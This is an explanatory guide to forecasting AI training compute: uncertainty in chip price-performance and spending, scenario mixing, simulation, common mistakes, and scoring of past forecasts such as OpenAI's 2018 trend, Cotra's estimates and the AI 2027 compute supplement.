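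Transistors are a favourable case because there are 38 years of data. The logarithm of their cost fell by 0.50 a year, which is a fall in cost of about 39% a year, and *K* was 0.24. Over ten years, this drift implies a 148-fold improvement. The bracket is 10 + 100 ÷ 37 ≈ 12.7, which gives a 90% interval from about 35-fold to 630-fold. Most of that width comes from future shocks, so more past data would narrow it only slightly.

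Farmer and Lafond tested the method on historical data, using earlier costs to forecast later ones. They began with 66 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels and computer memory, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

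Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by assuming that shocks persist, so that a good year tends to be followed by another. With 63% of each shock carrying over into the next year, the model matched both the size and the distribution of the errors. But they chose that percentage to fit the errors, and direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 25%. They also picked technologies that had improved over their whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. For a technology whose progress might stop, the errors could be larger.

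Technologies that improve faster also tend to be less predictable. A line fitted to Farmer and Lafond's data gives *K* ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly improvement, measured in natural logarithms. For AI chips improving by 37% a year, *K* would be about 0.26. With past data covering 15 yearly changes, a three-year forecast would then have a variance of about 0.28, compared with 0.034 in the table for 2030. Chips would account for 26% of the total variance instead of 4%, and the forecast's interval would extend a factor of 5.5 in each direction instead of 4.4.

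That is probably too pessimistic for 2030, because chip companies have already published much of their roadmaps for the next three years. But roadmaps don't determine prices, so the original 4% is probably too low. In either case, most of the uncertainty comes from the other inputs.

### Why trend lines look too certain

A standard regression assumes that the points' distances from the line are independent of each other. If the data come from a random walk, one shock moves every later point, but the regression treats those points as separate evidence for the slope.

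Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, show that the regression then understates the standard error of the slope by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of observations. In their simulated series of 100 observations with average growth of 2.5% per period, the regressions reported a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, but the estimated slopes varied by 0.51, twelve times as much.

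A good fit doesn't rule out this problem. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* finds that a straight line explains about 44% of the variation in a random walk with no trend, however long the series is. Bootstrapping individual points doesn't solve the problem, because it also treats the points as independent.

The 90% interval around the fitted line for Epoch AI's purchase series is 36% to 66% a year, which would mean a 3.4-fold to 7.6-fold improvement over four years. The random-walk method, which uses the changes between quarters, gives a much wider interval. The eleven quarterly changes average 0.085 in logarithms, or 40% a year, with a standard deviation of 0.096. For a forecast 16 quarters ahead, the bracket in the formula is 16 + 256 ÷ 11 ≈ 39. The central improvement is 3.9-fold, and the 90% interval runs from 1.3-fold to 12-fold.

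The wider interval is also approximate. The largest changes came in consecutive quarters, as buyers moved to Blackwell, and such clustering makes the formula's intervals too narrow. But jumps between chip generations may partly even out over several generations, which would make the intervals too wide. Twelve quarters of data are too few to tell which effect is larger.

A random walk can also be the wrong model. When Clements and Hendry simulated data that always returned to a fixed trend, the random-walk method gave an estimate of uncertainty about the growth rate that was ten times too large. For technology costs, Farmer and Lafond's tests favour the random walk, so it is the better default unless there is a reason to expect a return to the old trend.

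### Mixing scenarios

One bell curve can't represent a forecast in which most outcomes are ordinary but a new kind of hardware might change everything. A forecaster can instead give each possibility its own growth rate and probability. These scenarios cover ten years of chip improvement and are again illustrative:

| Scenario | Probability | Yearly factor | Improvement after ten years | Contribution to the mean |
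|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend continues | 60% | 1.4 | 29× | 17.4 |
| Slowdown | 30% | 1.2 | 6.2× | 1.9 |
| New hardware | 10% | 2.0 | 1,024× | 102.4 |

The median improvement is 29-fold, but the mean is about 122-fold, and 84% of the mean comes from the least likely scenario. Cutting that scenario's probability from 10% to 5%, and adding the other 5% to the past-trend scenario, would lower the mean to 72-fold without changing the median.

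Averaging the yearly factors before compounding them would hide all this. The average factor is 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.40, which compounds to a 29-fold increase, the same as if the new hardware had no effect.

The mean also depends on the assumption that the new hardware improves at a faster rate for all ten years. The earlier estimate for hardware such as photonic chips was a one-time gain of 3.6-fold. Combining that gain with the 1.4-fold annual trend gives 104-fold after ten years, and the mean of the three scenarios falls from 122-fold to about 30-fold. Before quoting a large mean, a forecaster should therefore check whether the new hardware would keep improving faster or give only a single jump.

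The median better describes a typical outcome. The mean is more useful for totals, such as the expected amount of computation that governments may have to regulate, but it depends heavily on guesses about rare events. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median partly because it doesn't require an estimate of the variance.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) combines two estimates of annual growth in total AI compute to forecast how many models will exceed regulators' compute thresholds by 2028. Past data suggested 6.3-fold growth a year, while a detailed projection gave 3.4-fold. The paper gives the projection three times the weight of the past data, which produces a median of 4.1-fold, and adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5.

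Averaging makes sense if both figures are imperfect measurements of the same rate. But the added variation gives a 90% interval of about 3.3 to 4.9, which excludes the higher estimate of 6.3, even though that estimate received a quarter of the weight. Over four years, growth would be 134-fold at the lower rate, 283-fold at the blended rate and 1,575-fold at the higher rate. If the two estimates describe different possible futures, the forecaster should keep them separate, because the blended rate would be wrong in both.

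### When chips and spending move together

Cheaper computation can raise spending. If a 1% fall in price leads buyers to purchase 1.5% more computation, they spend about 0.5% more. Spending can also make chips cheaper, since the costs of many products fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law or the experience curve.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law on 51 products and technologies. The law forecast costs about as well as a simple time trend, because production usually grew so smoothly that the two methods gave similar forecasts. This makes it hard to separate the effect of learning from the passage of time. If Wright's law does hold for AI chips, they would also improve more slowly if spending grew more slowly, making a very low forecast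 more likely.

Scarcity works in the opposite direction, because high spending can push up prices faster than factories can expand. Several prices rose during 2026:

- Rents rose by 160% for Nvidia's H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.
- Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and later reached $16,000, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. Its price-performance therefore almost halved without any change to the chip.
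- Nvidia warned its biggest customers to expect AI servers to cost 15% more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers*. A rise of that size cancels about nine months of improvement at 21% a year.

Memory costs may also push up chip prices. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who say HBM prices could more than double. HBM makes up about $2,900 of a B200's manufacturing cost, so a doubling would add about 8% to the $37,000 price of a GB200 if Nvidia passed on only the extra cost. If Nvidia also kept its gross margin at about 75%, the price would rise by about 31%.

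The covariance in the variance formula is the correlation times the two standard deviations. The next table applies several correlations to the first example, in which chips improve by 1.25–1.60 a year and spending grows by 1.3–3.0:

| Correlation between the two rates | Four-year 90% interval, factor in each direction | Variance removed by learning the exact chip rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 4.9 | About 0% |
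| 0 | 5.7 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 46% |

The correlation between chip progress and spending growth changes the width of the interval only moderately, but it has a large effect on how much a forecaster can learn about training compute from chip progress. At a correlation of 0.5, faster chip progress also suggests faster spending growth, and both raise the compute forecast. At −0.3, spending growth tends to be slower when chips improve faster, which roughly cancels the effect of the better chips.

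A correlation of 0.5 is probably too high. In this example, spending rises 0.5% when the price falls 1%, which implies a correlation of about 0.15 because so much else affects spending. For prices alone to produce a correlation of 0.5, buyers would have to purchase 2.7% more computation for every 1% fall in price. Scarcity could make the correlation negative for the next year or two, while cheaper chips and larger factories should make it positive over longer periods. A forecaster can start with a correlation of zero and then try −0.3 and 0.3.

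### Running a simulation

The variance formula can't easily handle several scenarios at once, or a limit on spending. A simulation can, and it needs only a spreadsheet or a short program:

1. Choose a starting value for each input, and make sure that prices, speeds and utilisation refer to the same number format.
2. Pick a scenario at random, according to the probabilities.
3. Draw two independent numbers, *z₁* and *z₂*, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Set the logarithm of chip growth to its central value plus SD_chips × *z₁*. Set that of spending growth to its central value plus SD_spending × (*ρz₁* + √(1 − *ρ*²) × *z₂*), where *ρ* is the correlation.
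4. Keep those two rates for the whole run. Step through the years, adding yearly noise and applying any limits.
5. Draw the one-off inputs, such as utilisation and the share of chips used, and multiply everything together.
6. Repeat 10,000 times and report the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.
7. Fix one input at its central value and run the simulation again. The fall in the variance shows how much that input matters.

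In 2023, Epoch AI used a simulation like this to forecast when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Spending in the model cannot grow forever, because each run has a limit based on world economic output:

**actual spending = limit × (1 − e^(−unlimited spending ÷ limit))**

With a spending limit of $1 trillion, a trend that would otherwise reach $500 billion reaches only $393 billion, and one that would reach $3 trillion reaches only $950 billion. Growth therefore slows well before spending reaches the limit.

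The model also has a separate term for gains from specialised hardware, including shorter number formats, so the assumption about specialisation is easy to see and change. In the median case, the term multiplies chip performance by about 1.26 a year on top of the GPU trend, up to a total of 250-fold. But 26% a year looks too high now that developers have used most of the gain from shorter formats, and designers are likely to add only about 5% a year when the format stays fixed.

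The published formula for that term also contains a mistake. It takes the larger of the accumulated gain and 250, but a limit requires the smaller. Anyone who copied it would give chips the full 250-fold gain from the first year. Running the simulation with one scenario and no limits would catch this kind of error, because it should then give the same variance as the formula.

### Common mistakes

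It is easy to count the gain from shorter number formats twice. GPU price-performance grew 69% a year when measured in each GPU's shortest format, but 43% a year in 16-bit arithmetic. Over four years, that difference compounds to almost exactly a factor of two. A forecaster who uses the 69% rate and then doubles the result for a move from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers has included that factor twice.

Longer training runs can similarly be counted twice. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the hardware cost of leading systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while the cost of training runs grew 2.4-fold, partly because runs were getting 1.4 times as long each year. Multiplying the 2.4 by a separate factor for run length would make the forecast 3.8 times too high after four years (1.4⁴).

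Combining the ends of the inputs' intervals gives a range that is far too wide. If every input in the 2030 forecast were at the bottom of its 90% interval, the run would be about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If every input were at the top, it would be about 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or about 630 times as large. But the chance that six independent inputs all fall below their 90% intervals is one in 64 million, and the correct interval for the forecast spans a factor of about 20.

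Drawing new growth rates every year makes the forecast interval too narrow, because high and low draws mostly cancel. With a standard deviation of 0.075 for the chip rate, the ten-year interval should extend a factor of 3.4 in each direction. If the simulation draws a new rate each year, the interval extends a factor of only 1.5.

Mixing measures can shift the whole forecast without making the range look wrong. For example, rents can rise while purchase prices stay the same, so a growth rate estimated from one may not apply to a budget for the other. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) warns against treating total stocks, yearly additions and market shares as interchangeable. AI chip sales were about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and total sales to date were about 20 million. If yearly sales stopped growing, the stock would still increase by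 about 65% the next year, so a forecaster who applied the growth rate of sales to the stock would wrongly predict no growth.

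## Checking past forecasts and updating a current one

Forecasters have been estimating AI compute since at least 2018, so some of their forecasts are old enough to score. Because training compute is a product, the error in a forecast splits up on a logarithmic scale, just as the variance does:

**ln(actual compute ÷ forecast) = ln(actual price-performance ÷ forecast) + ln(actual spending ÷ forecast) + similar terms for the other inputs**

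Errors in different inputs can cancel, so a forecast can get the total right while being wrong about both chips and spending.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an 11.5-fold increase each year. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays Go, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. OpenAI saw reasons to think the trend could continue for several more years.

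The trend broke almost at once. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³. On the same trend, the largest training run of mid-2020 would have taken about 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's own GPT-3, the leading language model of that year, took about 10²³, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The trend was about a thousand times too high after less than three years. Extended to mid-2025, it gives 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 50,000 times what Grok 4 took.

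OpenAI gave no separate rate for chips, so the error can't be split exactly, but chips can explain very little of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Chip price-performance would have had to grow about 3.8-fold a year, instead of 1.37-fold, for chips alone to raise that growth to 11.5-fold.

The main cause was that researchers had started from very little. AlexNet trained on two GPUs, and by 2016 large projects used up to 100. Even in 2018, the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars. OpenAI thought absolute limits were far away, because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But with chips improving by 37% a year, spending would have had to grow 8.4-fold a year to sustain the trend, going from $5 million to $1 trillion in less than six years.

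OpenAI also hoped for gains from start-ups designing AI chips, some of which claimed their chips would greatly improve speed per watt within a year or two. Specialisation did help, but mostly through Nvidia's tensor cores and Google's TPUs. Almost none of the largest training runs have used start-ups' chips.

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) warned that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. They were right, but that trend had already ended by the time they wrote, so their warning can't fairly be scored as a forecast of actual growth. Anyone who took it to mean that growth was about to stop would have been wrong, since Epoch AI estimates that compute has kept growing about fivefold a year.

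### Cotra's forecast of chips and spending

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI would match human abilities by estimating how much compute this would take and how quickly compute would grow. Astral Codex Ten scores this forecast together with a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, using a comparison by John Crox. The two forecasts implied that effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. Better algorithms would account for a factor of about 1.3, and compute itself for roughly 2.8.

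Compute actually grew about 3.6-fold a year. Over five years, the forecast would fall short by a factor of 3.5. The cause was neither chips nor spending, both of which Astral Codex Ten rates as close. Cotra and Davidson left out the length of training runs, which has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. Dividing 3.6 by 1.4 gives 2.6, slightly below their 2.8. (The outcome figures come from Epoch AI and include some projections, so this is not purely a comparison with past data.)

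The largest error was in the forecast for algorithms, which improved threefold a year. Cotra had said she had studied this input least. The equivalent weak point in the 2030 forecast is its estimate of the share of chips that a developer uses for one training run, which rests on very little published evidence.

In 2022 Cotra moved her expected date for transformative AI from the 2050s to 2040. That revision can't be scored as a chip forecast, because the date also depends on algorithms and on how much compute such an AI would need.

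### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario of very fast AI progress. Its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), is easier to score because it gives yearly figures. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25-fold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and higher production a factor of 1.65.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
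|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million in operation |
| World stock, mid-2026 | 27 million (between the year-end forecasts) | About 33 million sold |
| Spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | Nearly $1 trillion |
| Leading developer's average stock, 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents | About 1 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading developer's computing costs, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI) |
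| Leading developer's computing costs, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |

The mid-2026 outcome combines two sources. Epoch AI's sales estimates add up to about 12.6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, and *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports 2.6-fold growth in the total over the next year.

The forecast of the stock was good, but partly because Dean underestimated spending and overestimated how much compute each dollar would buy, and these errors offset each other. Dean expected chipmakers to produce 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If they produce about 30 million, as estimated earlier, output will be 1.2 times the forecast. Spending will be about 1.6 times the forecast, so each dollar will have bought about a quarter less compute than expected (1.2 ÷ 1.6 = 0.75). Higher memory prices probably explain some of this gap, and some of the money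 pays for buildings whose chips will arrive later.

Dean also correctly expected production to be limited by shortages of packaging and high-bandwidth memory rather than processor wafers, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports was the case in 2025. His estimate that all AI data centres would need 15 gigawatts in 2025 was too low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026) calculates that the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, or about 20 with the usual overheads.

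The training runs forecast in *AI 2027* are harder to check. Dean expected a run of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025 and one of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026. The largest run with a public estimate is still Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but developers have published too little about newer models for a fair comparison. Dean may have overestimated the share of computing that goes to training. He assumed 40%, but OpenAI's final training runs probably used less than a quarter of its computing in 2025.

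Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which pays for chips. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would be at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

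According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the group behind *AI 2027* now expects slower growth than it did in 2025. Europe 2031 assumes that growth in world AI compute will fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because lithography machines will be scarce. Dean's original forecast already included a milder slowdown, with growth in chip production falling to 1.25-fold a year after 2027.

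### Announced chips and shipped chips

Nvidia's recent chips have arrived roughly on time, but they take longer to make up most of what buyers have. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 200,000 B200s in the last quarter of that year, and dates the main increase in production to early and mid-2025. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up half of the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold.

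Rubin followed a similar path. In April 2025, Dean expected it to enter mass production in late 2026. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI, but sold about 200,000 of the chips in the following quarter.

Forecasters need to be more careful with announced speeds than with announced dates. In 2024, Nvidia's headline figure for its B200 Blackwell GPU was 20,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is the peak for sparse calculations on 4-bit numbers. The GPU's peak for dense 8-bit calculations is about 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, so using the headline figure to forecast dense 8-bit training would have overstated the chip's peak speed by a factor of four.

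Dean's forecast for Rubin was too high for 16-bit training and too low for 8-bit training. He expected 6,000 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, 2.4 times the B200's speed, mostly from a better manufacturing process and larger dies. Rubin reaches only 4,000 trillion, 1.6 times the B200's speed, in line with its transistor count. In 8-bit arithmetic, however, it is 3.5 times as fast as the B200. Dean overestimated the gain from manufacturing and didn't anticipate the redesign for shorter numbers.

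There is no equally good check on price-performance, because Epoch AI has to piece together Nvidia's prices from reports and analysts' estimates.

### What to read each quarter

Spending and the share of chips used for one run account for 75% of the variance in the 2030 forecast, before allowing for a change in number format. A forecaster should therefore spend more time on company accounts than on chip specifications.

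| Figure | Recent value | What it updates |
|---|---|---|
| New AI computing capacity sold | Growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Supply of chips |
| Average price-performance of chips sold, in 8-bit arithmetic | Growing about 40% a year, 2023–2025 | Chip trend |
| Nvidia's gross margin | 74.8% | One-time gains from lower prices |
| Capital spending by the five largest cloud companies | $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Spending one to two years ahead |
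| Packaging capacity and memory prices | Memory sold out through 2027 | Limits on supply |
| Largest single data centre | Capacity doubling every seven months | Size of the largest run |
| Number format and length of newly reported runs | 8-bit; up to about nine months | Utilisation and training time |

The capital spending figure comes from Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). It was 118% higher than a year earlier, and analysts expect the five companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more than their operations bring in, so lenders' decisions now matter too. Newcomer's *After Anthropic Euphoria, Nvidia, AMD & the Broader Market Offer a Harsh Reality Check* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that investment firms promised about $500 billion in data-centre loans in August but had lent none of it by late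 November.

OpenAI's capacity in 2027 could soon change the 2030 forecast. The company expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts that year, and Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts by the end of the year as an example. At the 2025 rent of about $13 billion per gigawatt, 12 gigawatts would cost about $156 billion a year. The central forecast has the leading developer spending only $75 billion in 2027 and about $113 billion in 2028. If OpenAI gets close to 12 gigawatts, the forecaster should raise the spending estimate. If it is still below 6, the central path is about right or slightly high.

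### How far one new chip should move the estimate

A new chip generation provides information about both the level of price-performance and its growth rate. The level should move all the way to the new figure once buyers have switched, because in Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model each surprise is permanent. The growth rate should move much less, since one generation may simply be unusually good or bad. The share of the surprise to accept is:

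**weight = V_rate ÷ (V_rate + V_noise ÷ n)**

Here V_rate is the variance of the forecaster's current estimate of the yearly rate, V_noise is the variance of yearly surprises and *n* is the number of years between the chips. The range for price-performance in the 2030 forecast implies a V_rate of about 0.0038. If yearly surprises have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the chips are two years apart, the weight is 0.0038 ÷ (0.0038 + 0.0113) ≈ 25%. The weight rises to 43% with a standard deviation of 0.10 and falls to 10% with 0.26, the figure based on Farmer and Lafond's data.

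Suppose Rubin's successor arrives after two years with 1.8 times the price-performance in the same number format, or growth of 34% a year. The forecaster had expected 21% a year, or 1.46 times over the two years. Price-performance is now 23% higher than expected, and the forecaster raises the expected growth rate from 21% to about 24%. Together, these changes raise the forecast for four years later by 36%. Using the full 34% growth rate would instead raise it by 86%.

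Gains from a new number format count towards the forecast level of chip speed, but not its growth rate. Rubin's 1.6-fold gain in 16-bit speed is therefore evidence about future growth, but its larger gain in 8-bit speed is not.

### A lull or a slowdown?

In early 2026 Epoch AI reported that total AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. In October it reported that new capacity was doubling every nine months. Because one figure covers total capacity and the other covers only new capacity, they do not by themselves show that growth slowed during 2026.

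The two headline figures differ mainly because they cover different periods. One headline describes total capacity and the other describes the new capacity companies add each quarter, but both figures, including the seven-month one, come from lines fitted to quarterly sales. The earlier line starts in 2022 and includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold, while the later one starts in 2024. Growth therefore slowed around the beginning of 2024, and comparing the two headlines provides no evidence of a further slowdown in 2026.

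Comparing a stock with its additions is still useful, because the stock's growth rate has to fall if additions grow more slowly than the stock. In the year to mid-2026, the total capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold, but *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that chips sold in the second quarter added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. Growth in agent capacity will therefore slow unless sales growth speeds up again.

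Quarterly sales also pause when buyers wait for the next chip. Comparing chip generations at the same age is one way to allow for this. Based on Epoch AI's sales table, Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H800 made for China, added about 0.6 million H100-equivalents from the last quarter of 2022 through the third quarter of 2023. Blackwell added 5.7 million in the same four quarters two years later. That is a 9.6-fold increase over two years, or 3.1-fold a year.

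Rubin's first four quarters end in July 2027, roughly two years after Blackwell's:

| Rubin sales in the first four quarters | Growth since Blackwell | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 36 million H100-equivalents | 2.5-fold a year | The pause in 2026 was a lull |
| 23 million | 2-fold a year | Mild slowdown |
| 13 million | 1.5-fold a year | Clear slowdown |

The top row requires about 4 million Rubin GPUs. At $100,000 each, they would bring in $400 billion, close to Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its October 2026 rate ($430 billion a year). Growth of 2.5-fold a year is therefore possible without higher revenue, but only if Rubin replaces Blackwell almost completely.

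Until those results arrive, spending is the best evidence of whether this is a lull or a slowdown. Customers keep ordering and capital budgets hold up in a lull, while they wait for new chips, but orders and budgets also fall in a slowdown. Nvidia's data-centre revenue and the cloud companies' capital spending both more than doubled over the year to autumn 2026. A lull is therefore the better explanation for now, although the unpaid loans are a reason to check again each quarter.

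### Signs of where the next gains will come from

A few observations would help settle whether future gains will come from specialised chips, ordinary scaling or new hardware. The changes suggested here are matters of judgement.

| Observation | Favours | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A new GPU's speed in a fixed format grows at least 20% more than its transistor count | Specialised chips | Raise the gain from design from 5% to 8–10% a year |
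| A custom chip costs half as much to make per FLOP/s as a GPU on the same process | Specialised chips | The same |
| A leading developer trains its largest model on a transformer-only chip | Specialised chips | Raise the gain from design above 10% for a few years |
| TSMC's A14 process arrives in 2028 with the promised density and power savings | Ordinary scaling | Keep the gain from manufacturing at 10% a year |
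| A14 slips by a year or more | Neither specialised chips nor new hardware, but less from ordinary scaling | Lower the gain from manufacturing to about 7% |
| An independent test shows cheaper training of a billion-parameter transformer on optical or analog chips | New hardware | Raise the probability of success by 2029 from 10% to about 40% |

A rise in custom chips' market share may only reflect Nvidia's high margins, so it is not on the list. If those margins fall, the forecaster should raise the level of price-performance once, without changing its growth rate.
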